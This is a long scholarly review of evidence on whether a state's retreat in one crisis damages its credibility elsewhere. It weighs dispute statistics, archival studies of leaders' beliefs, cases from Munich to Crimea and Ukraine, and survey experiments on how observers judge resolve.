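Disputes between great powers are a closer match for the rivalry between the United States and China, but there are fewer of them to study. *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi, 1992) covers pairs of great-power rivals from 1816 to 1975. A rival's past behaviour in disputes had a significant effect on whether a state started a new one, as did arms races and shifts in relative power. Nuclear weapons had no systematic effect.

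A year later the same researchers studied crises that had already begun. *The Escalation of Great Power Militarized Disputes* (Huth, Gelpi and Bennett 1993) covers 97 encounters between 1816 and 1984 in which one great power threatened force or built up its troops for a conflict and another answered with a threat of its own. Hypotheses drawn from deterrence theory predicted escalation much better than hypotheses based on the overall distribution of power among states.

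Across several studies, Paul Huth and his co-authors found that a state that had been conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in the next crisis with the same opponent. But reputation should be easiest to find in repeated dealings between the same two states, often over the same issue. These studies also often found that bullying made later crises go worse, which does not fit the idea that toughness always helps.

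*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) criticized the earlier studies for putting defenders that had handled their last crisis with an opponent well in the same category as defenders that had had no earlier crisis with that opponent. Some defenders may have had no earlier crisis because the opponent had never dared to test them. A past retreat looks more damaging when states that retreated are compared with this mixed group than when they are compared with states that stood firm in a similar crisis.

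Danilovic studied major powers' attempts to protect other countries between 1895 and 1985, and measured how important the region of the dispute was to each power. These regional interests strongly affected whether a confrontation arose and how it ended, and they predicted successful deterrence better than reputation did. Her result fits Schelling's example of California, where visible interests make the commitment believable, better than it fits his argument about Berlin.

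Crescenzi, Kathman and Long argue that a state in a crisis considers both its own history with the opponent and the opponent's reputation with other states. Crescenzi's own study of reputation found evidence that states become known for violence towards others. That supports the general idea that governments learn by watching, but a country with a violent record can still give way when threatened.

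The great-power sample is small for this question. Its 97 encounters are spread over 169 years that include the Concert of Europe, two world wars and most of the Cold War. If they were divided by whether the defender had recently retreated, whether it had retreated in another region, and whether a different rival was watching, some groups would have very few cases or none. The larger dyad-year study has plenty of observations, but most come from minor states. Its basic finding still holds when the sample is limited to neighbours and pairs that include a major power, which is somewhat reassuring.

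The study also has less independent evidence than its row count suggests. In a world of 100 states, a single retreat changes the record that 99 possible challengers can see for ten years. The study calculates its margins of error as though each pair of states supplied separate evidence. But a temporary problem that made the target vulnerable after its retreat would affect many pairs at once, so the real margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

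### Does a war in one place draw challenges elsewhere?

Diversion of force needs a different test, which is whether a state that is busy fighting attracts more challenges, whatever its reputation. Kim and James (2016), in *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry*, tested this for the United States between 1946 and 2000. They counted the disputes that each weaker state started each year, then compared the years when the United States was at war to the years when it was not.

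Overall, American wars made no consistent difference to how many disputes other states started. Kim and James then let the effect vary with how closely each state's alliances matched Washington's, which they used as a rough measure of its satisfaction with the American-led order. The scale runs from −1 for completely opposed alliances to +1 for identical ones. While the United States was at war, states below about −0.3 started more disputes, states above 0.2 started fewer, and those in between showed no significant change.

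Opportunistic aggression should produce roughly this pattern, since a hostile state has more reason than a friendly one to exploit a distraction. But only 87 of more than 7,000 yearly observations, just over 1%, fall below −0.3. The observations also cover very few American wars, chiefly Korea and Vietnam, because the same war counts for every state in a given year. Anything else unusual about those war years could explain the difference.

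The outcome measure is also too broad. It counts every dispute that a weaker state started, so a border clash between two countries of no interest to Washington can appear as a challenge to the American order. Kim and James suggest that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 partly because of the American position in Vietnam, but the last American combat troops had left Vietnam more than six months earlier.

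Results from the second measure of distraction fit the theory badly. The measure takes the American share of the world's military and economic capability and subtracts the shares of the potential challenger and of any states fighting the United States. A low number means the United States has little capability to spare. If this encouraged hostile states in particular, the link between low numbers and new disputes should be strongest among them. In all six versions of the model, the estimates instead imply that the link is stronger among states whose alliances resemble Washington's, though not all of the estimates are statistically significant.

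Great powers may react differently from weaker states. *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi 1995), the dataset behind their earlier study, includes whether each side was already in another dispute. That study found that a rival's current disputes mattered as well as its past ones. This supports looking at diversion and reputation together, but a significant effect does not by itself show that distraction invites attack. A rival already in a dispute may have fewer forces to spare, or it may have mobilised and become harder to surprise.

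Even a clear rise in challenges to a distracted state would not prove opportunism. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* reports that states in civil wars are much more likely to get into disputes with other states. These disputes were more often about the civil war itself, for instance because a neighbour intervened or the fighting crossed a border, than about neighbours taking advantage, which is what observers have usually suspected. Likewise, an American war in one theatre could cause clashes with the enemy's partners in another, even if nobody had waited for American ships to leave.

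### Hidden weakness, selection and what rivals believed

A common cause such as national decline could by itself produce numbers like Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's. Suppose that 20 of 100 states are in decline, and that challengers can see decline directly and ignore retreats. In a given year, half of the declining states and 10% of the 80 steady states yield in a dispute. The following year, 20% of the declining states and 5% of the steady states face a challenge.

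In this example, 18 of the 100 states yield. Ten of those 18 are in decline and eight are steady, and the average risk of a challenge across all 18 is 13.3%. Only ten of the other 82 states are in decline, and the average risk across all 82 is 6.8%. States that yielded are therefore almost twice as likely to face a challenge, about the same ratio as in the real data, even though reputation plays no part in the example.

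Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's controls remove some of this problem. They include measures of capabilities, which should capture a shrinking army or economy. One test also compared each pair of states only with itself in other years, which removes any weakness that never changes, and past yielding still predicted new challenges. Neither step removes a temporary weakness that rivals notice but that isn't in the data, such as a divided cabinet or low army morale.

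The other results don't settle whether reputation or weakness explains the pattern. General weakness should invite challenges of every kind, so it doesn't easily explain why territorial retreats predict territorial challenges much better than other retreats do. Local weakness could explain this. Wiegand (2011), in *Militarized territorial disputes*, notes that territorial quarrels are more likely to turn military when the land has strategic or ethnic value and the states are neighbours or rivals. A country with valuable, badly defended land on its border may well give way there once and then face another demand. The finding about leaders doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since a national reputation and a national weakness would both outlast a change of government.

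Selection can also push the estimate down. Governments choose when to yield, and a government that expects a retreat to ruin its reputation has a strong reason to stand firm. If leaders are good at judging this, the retreats in the data are disproportionately the harmless ones, and a forced retreat would do more damage than the average suggests. Studying the start of disputes, as the dyad-year study does, avoids the worst of the selection problem that Fearon found in data on crises, but it can't show what would have happened if the states that yielded had refused.

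One way to avoid this problem is to compare leaders who differ in ways that have little to do with the crisis at hand. In *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, Dafoe (2012) compared American presidents from the South, where he argues that a culture of honour makes a reputation for toughness more important, with presidents from elsewhere. He also compared leaders early in their time in office, when they have yet to establish a reputation, with the same leaders later on. Both comparisons supported his predictions about how concern for reputation affects conflict, and he concluded that such concern is an extremely important cause of war. His evidence concerns leaders' desire for a reputation, and a leader could fight hard for one that rivals ignore.

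The sharpest published objection to the dyad-year study concerns what rivals believed. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist, argued that the United States carried out every threat it made in crises to change another state's behaviour between 1945 and 2007, yet after the Cold War those threats failed more often than they succeeded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answered that she was looking at too late a stage, because reputation matters mainly for general deterrence. By the time a crisis begins, a challenger has already adjusted its demands to what it believes about the defender, and both sides are getting new information.

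In her rejoinder, War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), Pfundstein Chamberlain pointed out that their statistics measure how a state's earlier disputes ended, not what anybody believed. In her view, the results show only that states good at winning disputes fight less often afterwards. She also divided resolve into a willingness to start military action, to accept losses from it and to inflict violence on the enemy. The United States showed plenty of willingness to start military action but little to accept losses when it bombed Libya in 2011 while ruling out ground troops.

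The objection is stronger against the result for victories, because winning a war demonstrates power as well as resolve, and either might keep a rival away. The researchers concede that a victory could earn a state a reputation for strength rather than for resolve. The objection is weaker against the result for yielding, which covers only states that never used force and so excludes those that simply lost a war. Even there, the data can show that Vesk challenged Norland two years after Norland yielded to another state, but not whether planners in Vesk considered the earlier dispute.

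## Archives: what leaders concluded from a rival's retreat elsewhere

Minutes, diaries and intelligence reports sometimes show what officials thought about a rival's earlier retreat. A historian starts with a retreat, finds the papers of a government that watched it, and collects every passage in which officials predict whether the retreating state will fight next time. The reasons they give matter as much as the predictions. A minister who expects a rival to stay out because it stayed out last year is judging it by its reputation, but one who points out that the rival has only two divisions in the region, or has never cared about the place, does not seem to be relying on reputation.

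Political scientists who read the record this way in the 1990s and 2000s mostly doubted that a retreat in one place damaged a state's credibility elsewhere. They found that leaders worried a great deal about their own reputations but paid little attention to anybody else's.

### Soviet lessons from the Third World

American governments fought in Vietnam, and intervened in other poor countries, partly to impress Moscow. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf examined what Moscow learned from such conflicts. His cases included Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and Soviet losses such as the 1966 coup against a friendly government in Ghana and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. Including the losses makes it possible to compare how Soviet leaders talked after American setbacks and after American successes.

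Hopf found that the gains did not lead Soviet leaders to expect American weakness in Europe and East Asia, as would be expected if all commitments were interdependent. According to Fisher's (2016) summary of his work in *The Credibility Trap*, they were puzzled that the United States sacrificed so many lives in Vietnam for a war it was clearly losing. Hopf concluded that fighting in the Third World to deter Moscow was unnecessary and counterproductive. But he called the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 a boon for deterrence theory, though he thought the theory needed broadening.

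Hopf's finding is about lessons carried from poor countries to the main theatres of the Cold War, so a Soviet leader could still have expected the Americans to stay out of Angola because of Vietnam. Hopf also worked largely from public statements by Soviet leaders and specialists. They had good reason to boast about American weakness, so it is informative that they didn't do so when discussing Europe, but they also had reason to hide any plans to exploit that weakness.

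### Retreats put down to circumstances

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, offered a psychological explanation for such findings. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Officials welcome a rival's retreat, so they attribute it to something temporary, such as an unprepared army, and don't count on a repeat. They dislike a rival's firmness, so they decide that the rival is stubborn by nature. With allies, they attribute a retreat to character and firmness to circumstances, because they dislike the first and welcome the second.

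| What the observer sees | Likely explanation | Resulting reputation |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | Character | Resolute |
| An adversary backs down | Circumstances | None |
| An ally stands firm | Circumstances | None |
| An ally backs down | Character | Irresolute |

If Mercer's theory is right, a retreat does more harm among friends than among enemies. The dispute statistics fit only half of what the theory predicts about adversaries. Recent victors did face fewer challenges, but states that had yielded faced more, which Mercer would not expect.

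He compared his theory with deterrence theory in three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. In the second, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina with German backing, and Russia, still recovering from its defeat by Japan, gave way. A German official who blamed that retreat on the state of the Russian army had to revise his forecast as the army recovered. One who blamed the Russian character would have wrongly expected Russia to retreat again in 1914.

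Mercer later made the same argument about Korea. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes his account of Dean Acheson, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake and expected near-panic in Europe if the United States did nothing. The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"* reproduces the passage in which Mercer writes that the French instead feared American resolve would bring a major war over territory of no strategic importance. This is good evidence that Acheson misread his allies. But Truman's warning was about aggressors, and French fears don't show what Stalin would have concluded if the United States had not intervened.

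### Khrushchev's bluffs and Hitler's forecasts

From 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened to force the Western allies out of West Berlin, but he let the matter drop each time. For *What causes credibility?*, a 2001 doctoral thesis, Press used American and British archives to study how officials judged Soviet threats in three crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that Soviet credibility grew over those years, though it should have been gone by 1962 if broken threats destroyed credibility. Officials judged it by the current balance of power and interests, even though they worried constantly about their own reputation in Moscow.

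Khrushchev's bluffs could have damaged his reputation even though his threats grew more credible. Suppose officials in 1958 saw a 60% chance that he was willing to fight and a 50% chance that his forces were able to, which makes the threat 30% credible if the two are independent. If his bluffs cut the first figure to 50% while new missiles raised the second to 80%, the threat would become more credible, at 40%. The stronger evidence is therefore the reasoning Press found in the papers, in which officials did not use the earlier bluffs to predict what Khrushchev would do.

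The 1930s are a harder test for a sceptic, since Truman and many later presidents took their lesson from that decade. Britain and France accepted German troops in the Rhineland in 1936 and the break-up of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Yet Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, argues that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by this record. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany.

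One well-known document does show a leader judging his rivals by their past conduct. According to notes of a speech on 22 August 1939, Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms, and that he had seen them at Munich. But he was trying to reassure officers who feared a war with Britain and France, and he also argued in the same speech that the Allies were badly armed. A historian can't tell from the notes how much of Hitler's confidence came from Munich.

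### Lessons learned before the crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer the sceptics as they answer Pfundstein Chamberlain, by arguing that it is too late to look for reputation once a crisis has begun. Observers who have seen a state retreat have already revised their view of its interests, so they have no need to mention the retreat again.

Suppose Norland backs down over a strait in March, and Vesk's intelligence staff then revise their yearly assessment to say that Norland puts little value on distant waters. In October, Vesk's ministers meet about an island and agree that Norland has little interest in it and few ships nearby. Their judgment about Norland's interests came from the retreat, but a historian who reads only the October minutes will find one judgment about interests and another about power, and will conclude that reputation played no part.

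If silence during a crisis proves little, believers in reputation could use that to excuse any lack of evidence, so they have to say what would count against their view. The best evidence would be the assessments written between the retreat and the next crisis. If Vesk's staff left theirs unchanged after March, they learned nothing from the retreat.

The reply is strongest against Press because he studied decisions made during crises. In a remark that Dartmouth quotes, he limits his claim to a country's credibility "at least during crises". He also accepted that using a rival's record to judge its interests would be evidence for reputation, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo complain that he paid much less attention to that possibility. The reply is weaker against Hopf because he asked what Soviet leaders learned from an American success or failure, and a lesson should be easiest to find soon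 after the event.

### The Falklands, 1982

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina had long claimed. The junta was confident that Britain would not fight for the islands. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez believed that Britain had always preferred a deal to force since the Suez crisis of 1956. His most recent example was Rhodesia, where in his view Britain had abandoned 600,000 British subjects.

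The Argentines discussed these precedents before they invaded. Afterwards, their representatives repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war, without revisiting how they had reached that view. A study covering only the period from the invasion to the British fleet's arrival would therefore have found no direct sign of reputation, as the "already built in" argument predicts.

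The Argentine case is also a fairly clear example of credibility spillover between theatres, since Suez is in Egypt, Rhodesia was in southern Africa, and Argentina had not been Britain's opponent in either place. But all three disputes, including Argentina's own with Britain, were colonial, so the case fits the statistical finding that lessons carry over best between similar disputes. It does not support the idea that any retreat, anywhere, is enough to damage credibility elsewhere.

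The passage about Suez and Rhodesia is limited evidence because it paraphrases Costa Méndez's view, and a defeated minister may want his miscalculation to look reasonable. Argentina also had more direct evidence, because Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the area. A sceptic could argue that this was enough to explain the junta's confidence. The precedents also leave out Borneo, where Britain fought Indonesian forces in the 1960s to protect Malaysia. The junta already wanted the islands, so it had a motive to overlook cases in which Britain had fought.

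The junta's forecast was also wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands. A reputation for giving way may help start a war even when it poorly predicts what the defender will do.

### American threats from Bosnia to Syria

In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2015) accuse the sceptics of refuting a theory that no serious scholar holds, in which past conduct alone decides whether a threat is believable. They argue that a credible threat requires a defender to make clear what it forbids, show that it cares, have the means to act, and demonstrate its willingness to use them. Past conduct is evidence of that willingness, and it matters more in some crises than in others. They also doubt that a president can learn much about threatening a small state from the diplomacy of 1905 or from confrontations between nuclear superpowers.

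Harvey and Mitton's cases are American confrontations with weaker opponents after the Cold War. In Bosnia, NATO began a large bombing campaign on 30 August 1995 and soon paused it for talks. Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, accepted two of its three main demands but refused to pull his heavy weapons back from Sarajevo. Harvey and Mitton argue that after years of Western threats that led to little action, he had reason to doubt that the bombing would last. NATO resumed it on 5 September, and he accepted the third demand nine days later. The West's reputation was formed and then corrected within a single conflict, so the case is weak evidence about other theatres.

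Kosovo is a more relevant case. Late in 1998 the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke warned Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, that he faced massive bombing. Milošević replied that he was sure it would be "very polite". Harvey and Mitton trace his confidence to limited Western air strikes in Bosnia and Iraq, and to a belief that Americans would not accept casualties. NATO later bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Milošević may not have meant the remark, since he was speaking to the man who had just threatened him and had reason to sound unimpressed. The historians whom Harvey and Mitton quote on his reasoning say only that he "might have" come to believe that NATO would not last.

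For Iraq they cite captured government records as evidence that Saddam Hussein thought the United States was afraid of casualties. They argue that in 2003 he therefore expected either air strikes alone, as in 1998, or an invasion that would stop short of Baghdad, as in 1991. But those records date from 1990 and 1991, so they can't show what he thought in 2003.

Pfundstein Chamberlain, writing in War on the Rocks, also thinks that Saddam studied earlier American wars. In her account, he fully believed that the United States would attack, but resisted because he doubted that it would accept the sacrifices needed to overthrow him. Despite the dispute between them, both accounts hold that Saddam learned from American conduct that the United States was readier to start a fight than to finish it. Carrying out a threat with a few days of air strikes would have confirmed that impression, which is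 a problem for anyone who recommends limited strikes to build credibility.

Harvey and Mitton's boldest claim is that an American threat worked in Syria in 2013, even though American interests there were slight. In August 2012 President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin, a nerve gas, and Obama prepared air strikes. He never launched them, because Russia persuaded President Bashar al-Assad to give up his declared chemical weapons. Most observers saw this as an American retreat, but Harvey and Mitton argue that Assad and Putin took the threat seriously because they had learned from Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya that a small American air campaign might grow. They produce no record of either man reasoning this way. At an important step in their argument, they write that Russian officials "no doubt"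 explained the danger to Assad.

Gregory Miller, whose own research supports the view that reputation matters, critically reviewed the book that followed their article. In *Fighting for Credibility*, published in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he objects that the case studies run to fewer than 15 pages each, rely on assumptions about what leaders were thinking, and mix up the reputations of NATO, the United States and individual presidents. He also rejects the idea that Syria was a victory for American credibility, since the Syrian government went on using chemical weapons and Russia then invaded Crimea, further testing American resolve. His objection about chemical weapons is strong, but the one about Crimea depends on a connection between Syria and Crimea that Russians have denied.

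### From the red line to Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in February and March 2014, about six months after Obama called off the strikes, and Western commentators immediately connected the two. Fisher quotes the columnist Marc Thiessen, who wrote in March that Putin expected Obama to talk tough and then look for a way out, as he had with Assad. Natan Sharansky, a former Soviet dissident and Israeli politician, makes the same connection in The New York Sun's *Ukraine War Began With American Weakness on Syria*. Both men inferred Putin's thinking from outside.

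In 2016 the journalist Julia Ioffe asked people in Moscow about the theory that America's retreat from its red line in Syria had encouraged Russia to annex Crimea. A surprised source in the Russian Foreign Ministry told her that the two events were not connected at all, according to extracts in The American Conservative's *Syria Hawks Were Completely Wrong About the ‘Red Line’ and Ukraine*. Fyodor Lukyanov, a journal editor known for conveying the Kremlin's views, said that somebody had made the theory up. *America’s Reputation* quotes another of the Russians, Igor Korotchenko, as saying that nobody saw the red-line episode as a moment of weakness. Western columnists had no such Russian statements to draw on. But Ioffe's sources were speaking to an American magazine two years after the annexation, and Russians close to the government would hardly want to describe it as opportunism.

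In a 2015 television film, Putin said he gave the order to start work on taking Crimea at the end of an all-night meeting on 23 February 2014, just after Ukraine's pro-Russian president had fled. In a speech in March 2014, he spoke of the danger of a NATO navy in Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and cited Kosovo's Western-backed independence as a precedent. So he connected Crimea to Western conduct elsewhere, but as a grievance and a legal argument. LobeLog's *Ukraine and Syria* also stresses two local causes, NATO's promise of membership to Ukraine and the uprising of February 2014.

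Obama thought it was easy to refute the theory that the reversal over Syria had emboldened Putin. In the interview discussed in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Resolve Fairy Strikes Again*, he replied that Putin had gone into Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Hof (2016), in *President Obama's Atlantic Interview*, criticised him for dismissing the theory. Georgia counts against a simple reputation story, since few people thought Bush was reluctant to use force. It counts less against diversion of force, because more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq at the time.

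The Ukrainian causes explain why Putin wanted Crimea and why he moved when he did, but not how he expected Washington to respond. Syria could have changed that expectation. It can't have changed his estimate of the risk of war by much, because the United States had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine. If he had put the chance of American military intervention at 3% before the red-line episode, the episode could have lowered it by three percentage points at most. It could have had a larger effect on his forecast of sanctions or arms deliveries. To find out whether it did, a historian would need Russian estimates of the American reaction from before and after September 2013, and no open source contains them.

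### From Kabul to Kyiv

The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 as American forces completed their withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following February. In a presidential debate in June 2024, Donald Trump said that Putin decided to invade after seeing the withdrawal. Like the columnists on Syria, he was inferring someone else's thoughts.

Four days after Kabul fell, Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council and one of Putin's closest advisers, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that its status as a major American ally had not saved the Afghan government. He said supporters of the American choice in Ukraine could expect a similar fate. This is an explicit claim of credibility spillover, but Patrushev might have made it to frighten Ukrainians, whether or not he believed it. It also doesn't show that the comparison influenced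 Russia's later decision to invade Ukraine.

Russian leaders' stated reasons for invading mostly concerned Ukraine itself. Russia in Global Affairs, introducing an interview with Lukyanov, notes that Russian leaders and experts had consistently described Ukrainian membership of NATO as a threat. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, Putin published a long essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. In December his government demanded a formal end to NATO's enlargement. On the morning of the invasion he cited Western military action in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria as proof that the West used force as it pleased. That complaint does not suggest that he thought the West had lost its resolve, although he was justifying a war and may have kept his real calculations to himself.

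The timing is also inconclusive. Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, before the collapse in Kabul, but the United States had agreed in February 2020 to leave Afghanistan, so Russian planners could already have drawn a lesson from that decision. The withdrawal also freed American forces for use elsewhere, which should have made Russia more cautious if its decision depended on whether those forces were tied down. And Putin could have concluded that American soldiers would stay out of Ukraine without considering Afghanistan, because President Biden said in December 2021 that sending them was not on the table.

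Putin may still have concluded from the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Western governments would quarrel among themselves or soon tire of helping Ukraine. Only records of his private discussions in 2021 and early 2022, which outsiders don't have, could show whether he did.

### Whose papers historians can read

The best records come from governments that lost wars, such as Nazi Germany and Saddam's Iraq, and from democracies that open their files after several decades. Press's work on Berlin and Cuba therefore shows how Americans and Britons judged Soviet threats. The public argument is usually about how Moscow or Beijing judges American threats, and the two kinds of judgment could differ.

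Even extensive archives have gaps. Officials may not record what everyone in the room already believes, and a state that releases its papers selectively can leave out embarrassing ones. Private papers also contain much advocacy. An adviser who wants war has reason to cite a rival's past retreats, while one who opposes it will cite the size of the rival's fleet. Either may have made up his mind on other grounds, as Hitler perhaps had when he spoke to his generals about Munich.

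China is the largest gap in the archival record. In the 2000s its Foreign Ministry opened files dating up to 1965 to researchers, but it withdrew most of them around 2013, and the Communist Party's records of recent decisions are closed. Ketian Zhang's 2019 study of coercion in the South China Sea, which *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* cites, is mainly about the reputation Beijing wants for itself. Evidence of how Chinese leaders interpret an American retreat comes mostly from statements meant for foreign readers. In August 2021 the state-run *Global Times* told Taiwan's governing party to treat the fall of Kabul as a lesson, and Patrushev gave the Ukrainians a similar message that week.

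## Experiments on how people judge resolve

Political scientists can use invented crises to run tests similar to those historians cannot run on real ones, such as replaying 1938 with a firmer Britain to see whether Hitler's forecasts change. In a survey experiment, each person reads a randomly assigned version of a story, so the groups reading each version are alike on average. If people who read that a country backed down last time expect less resolve from it than people who read that it stood firm, the difference between the stories caused the difference in belief.

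### Countries and their leaders

Renshon and colleagues used this method to test whether a reputation belongs to a country or to the leader who earned it. In August 2014 they paid 1,804 people in the United States to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B. The researchers also varied whether A still had the same leader, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

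On average, respondents who read that country A had backed down in earlier disputes put the chance that it would stand firm this time at 35%, compared with 80% among those who read that it had stood firm. The military balance made no difference to this 45-point gap. When A had changed leaders since the earlier disputes, the gap shrank to 35 points, which the researchers attribute to the country's own reputation. That reputation might instead belong to a ruling party or an army, since those also outlast a leader. Keeping the same leader added 24 points to the gap if he had complete control over foreign policy and 16 if he had very little. In the dispute statistics, too, a retreat still counted against a country after the leader responsible had gone.

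People who know almost nothing about Country A can judge it by little except its record, so the researchers ran a second study with real countries in February 2015. In the scenario, taken from a Brookings Institution war game, Iran has walked out of nuclear talks, terrorists it backs have killed American tourists and scientists, and the United States has blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. A record of standing firm raised participants' estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added 11 points if he was influential and 5 if he wasn't. The effects were smaller than in the abstract story but followed the same pattern.

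Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) considers leaders' statements as well as their actions. Drawing on survey experiments and archives, she argues that a leader's statements create expectations, and that failing to meet them damages the leader's reputation. Schelling made a similar point about the Berlin Wall.

The 45-point gap is limited evidence of crisis linkage for two reasons. Country A's earlier disputes were with the same opponent, so the experiment doesn't test what a third country would learn by watching. The experiment also lacked a control group that read nothing about A's past, so the gap measures only the difference between a good record and a bad one, and the retreat may account for little of it. Even Mercer could accept the Iran result, because in his theory an adversary's firmness alone would produce a gap.

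### Past actions compared with power and interests

Press argued that officials in a crisis look at the balance of power and interests and ignore a country's past record. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, had Americans weigh all of these at once in a conjoint experiment. Participants in such an experiment judge a series of profiles, and researchers randomize each feature separately, so countries with strong armies are no more likely than others to have a record of backing down. Researchers can then estimate the effect of a retreat by comparing all the profiles that include one with all those that don't, because the other features are similar on average in both groups.

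The respondents gave considerable weight to capabilities, each side's stakes, past actions and costly signals, which are moves such as mobilising troops that a bluffer would rather avoid. So people still used past actions when they had information about power and interests. They also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, although a well-known theory holds that democratic threats are more believable because voters punish leaders who back down.

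A group of elite decision makers agreed with the American public about costly signals and democracies. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that elites give past actions the same weight as the public does. Elites also differ among themselves. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment with Israeli elites, in which the effect of a costly signal depended partly on the person's own attitude to military force.

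### What a leader does at home

In August 1981 Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that officials in Moscow were impressed. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) tested whether domestic decisions like this one change what people expect of a leader in an international crisis.

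In June 2021, 1,878 respondents read about a dispute between the United States and an invented autocracy called Arcadia. Each respondent read profiles of five possible Arcadian leaders and judged how likely each leader was to send the navy into a disputed sea if the United States blockaded it. Each profile showed whether the leader had stood firm or backed down in four choices at home and one in an earlier international crisis.

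| What the leader had done, compared with the softer alternative | Rise in the chance that a respondent expected force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 points |
| Used violence against protesters | 24 points |
| Seized power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 points |
| Went ahead with a controversial speech | About 2 points |

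The first two effects are too close to tell apart statistically. A second experiment, run in January 2022 with 486 respondents, replaced the Arcadian leader with a future Chinese one. This time, fighting in an earlier crisis had a larger effect than repressing protests. The effect of repression was about 80% as large when the researchers used the full six-point answer scale, and two-thirds as large when they reduced the answers to likely or unlikely. A domestic choice can therefore matter a great deal, but only the first experiment suggests that it can matter as much as fighting in a crisis.

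The researchers interpret these results as judgments about how much cost a leader will bear, but respondents may instead have been judging how brutal he was. In the second experiment, a leader who had police burn down a village thought to harbour terrorists gained more of a reputation than one who fought terrorism lawfully. The researchers suggest that a lack of ethics contributes to expectations of force. In a follow-up question to the first experiment, a leader's execution of his sister over a personal dispute raised estimates of his resolve more than military experience did. A brutal leader may well be more likely to use force, but these results don't show what people conclude from a choice that involves no violence.

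### Cost similarity and salience

Goldfien and colleagues explain the ranking in the table by cost similarity and salience. Cost similarity is how closely the costs of standing firm in the earlier choice resemble the costs of war. Shooting protesters kills people, as war does, while blocking a health care compromise mostly makes a leader less popular. Salience is how much the earlier choice matters to the leader compared with foreign policy. A government may stand firm over something minor just to impress its rivals, as a weak chain store does. A leader facing mass protests is more concerned with surviving than with impressing foreigners, so his behaviour reveals more about his resolve.

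The *Appendix to "The Domestic Sources of International Reputation"* models this as a two-round game. First, a defender stands firm or backs down over a domestic or international issue. A challenger observes this and then decides whether to threaten the defender with war. Cost similarity, α, is the probability that the defender's cost of standing firm is the same in both rounds, and it plays much the same role as *r* in the Norland example. Salience, θ, is the weight of the first round relative to the second, and it equals 1 for an ordinary international crisis.

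Suppose the defender values the prize in each round at 0.6 and has an even chance of winning if it fights. Its private cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will fight in the second round only if that cost is below 0.3, so the challenger initially believes there is a 30% chance that it will.

| First-round choice | α | θ | Belief after the defender stands firm | Belief after it backs down |
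|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international crisis | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| Half as similar, five times as salient | 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 16% |
| Mostly unrelated costs, five times as salient | 0.1 | 5 | 33% | 28% |

In the crisis, every defender with a cost below 0.9 stands firm, but two-thirds of them are bluffing to avoid a second challenge. Standing firm therefore raises the challenger's belief that the defender is resolved only from 30% to 33%. A choice that is half as similar but five times as salient separates resolved defenders from weak ones about as well, because fewer defenders bluff. Once costs are mostly unrelated, extra salience helps very little.

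If either quantity is below a minimum level, the challenger learns nothing from the defender's first choice. If α were zero, a retreat in the first round would even be weak evidence that the defender is ready to fight in the second, because such a defender has less need to build a reputation early. The challenger would then have no reason to reward firmness, and reputation building would break down.

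The game gives all international crises the same costs and salience. Goldfien and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but say they did it to make the test harder for domestic choices. Like the chain-store models, the game therefore assumes that credibility carries over between theatres and cannot test whether it does.

### From one theatre to another

The second experiment by Goldfien and colleagues involves two theatres. Respondents read about a Chinese leader's earlier border dispute with India in the Himalayas, then predicted whether he would use force against the United States in the South China Sea. They thought he was more likely to do so if he had stood firm against India, even though the opponent, place and terrain were all different. However, the same leader made both decisions, and his record against India appeared directly above the question.

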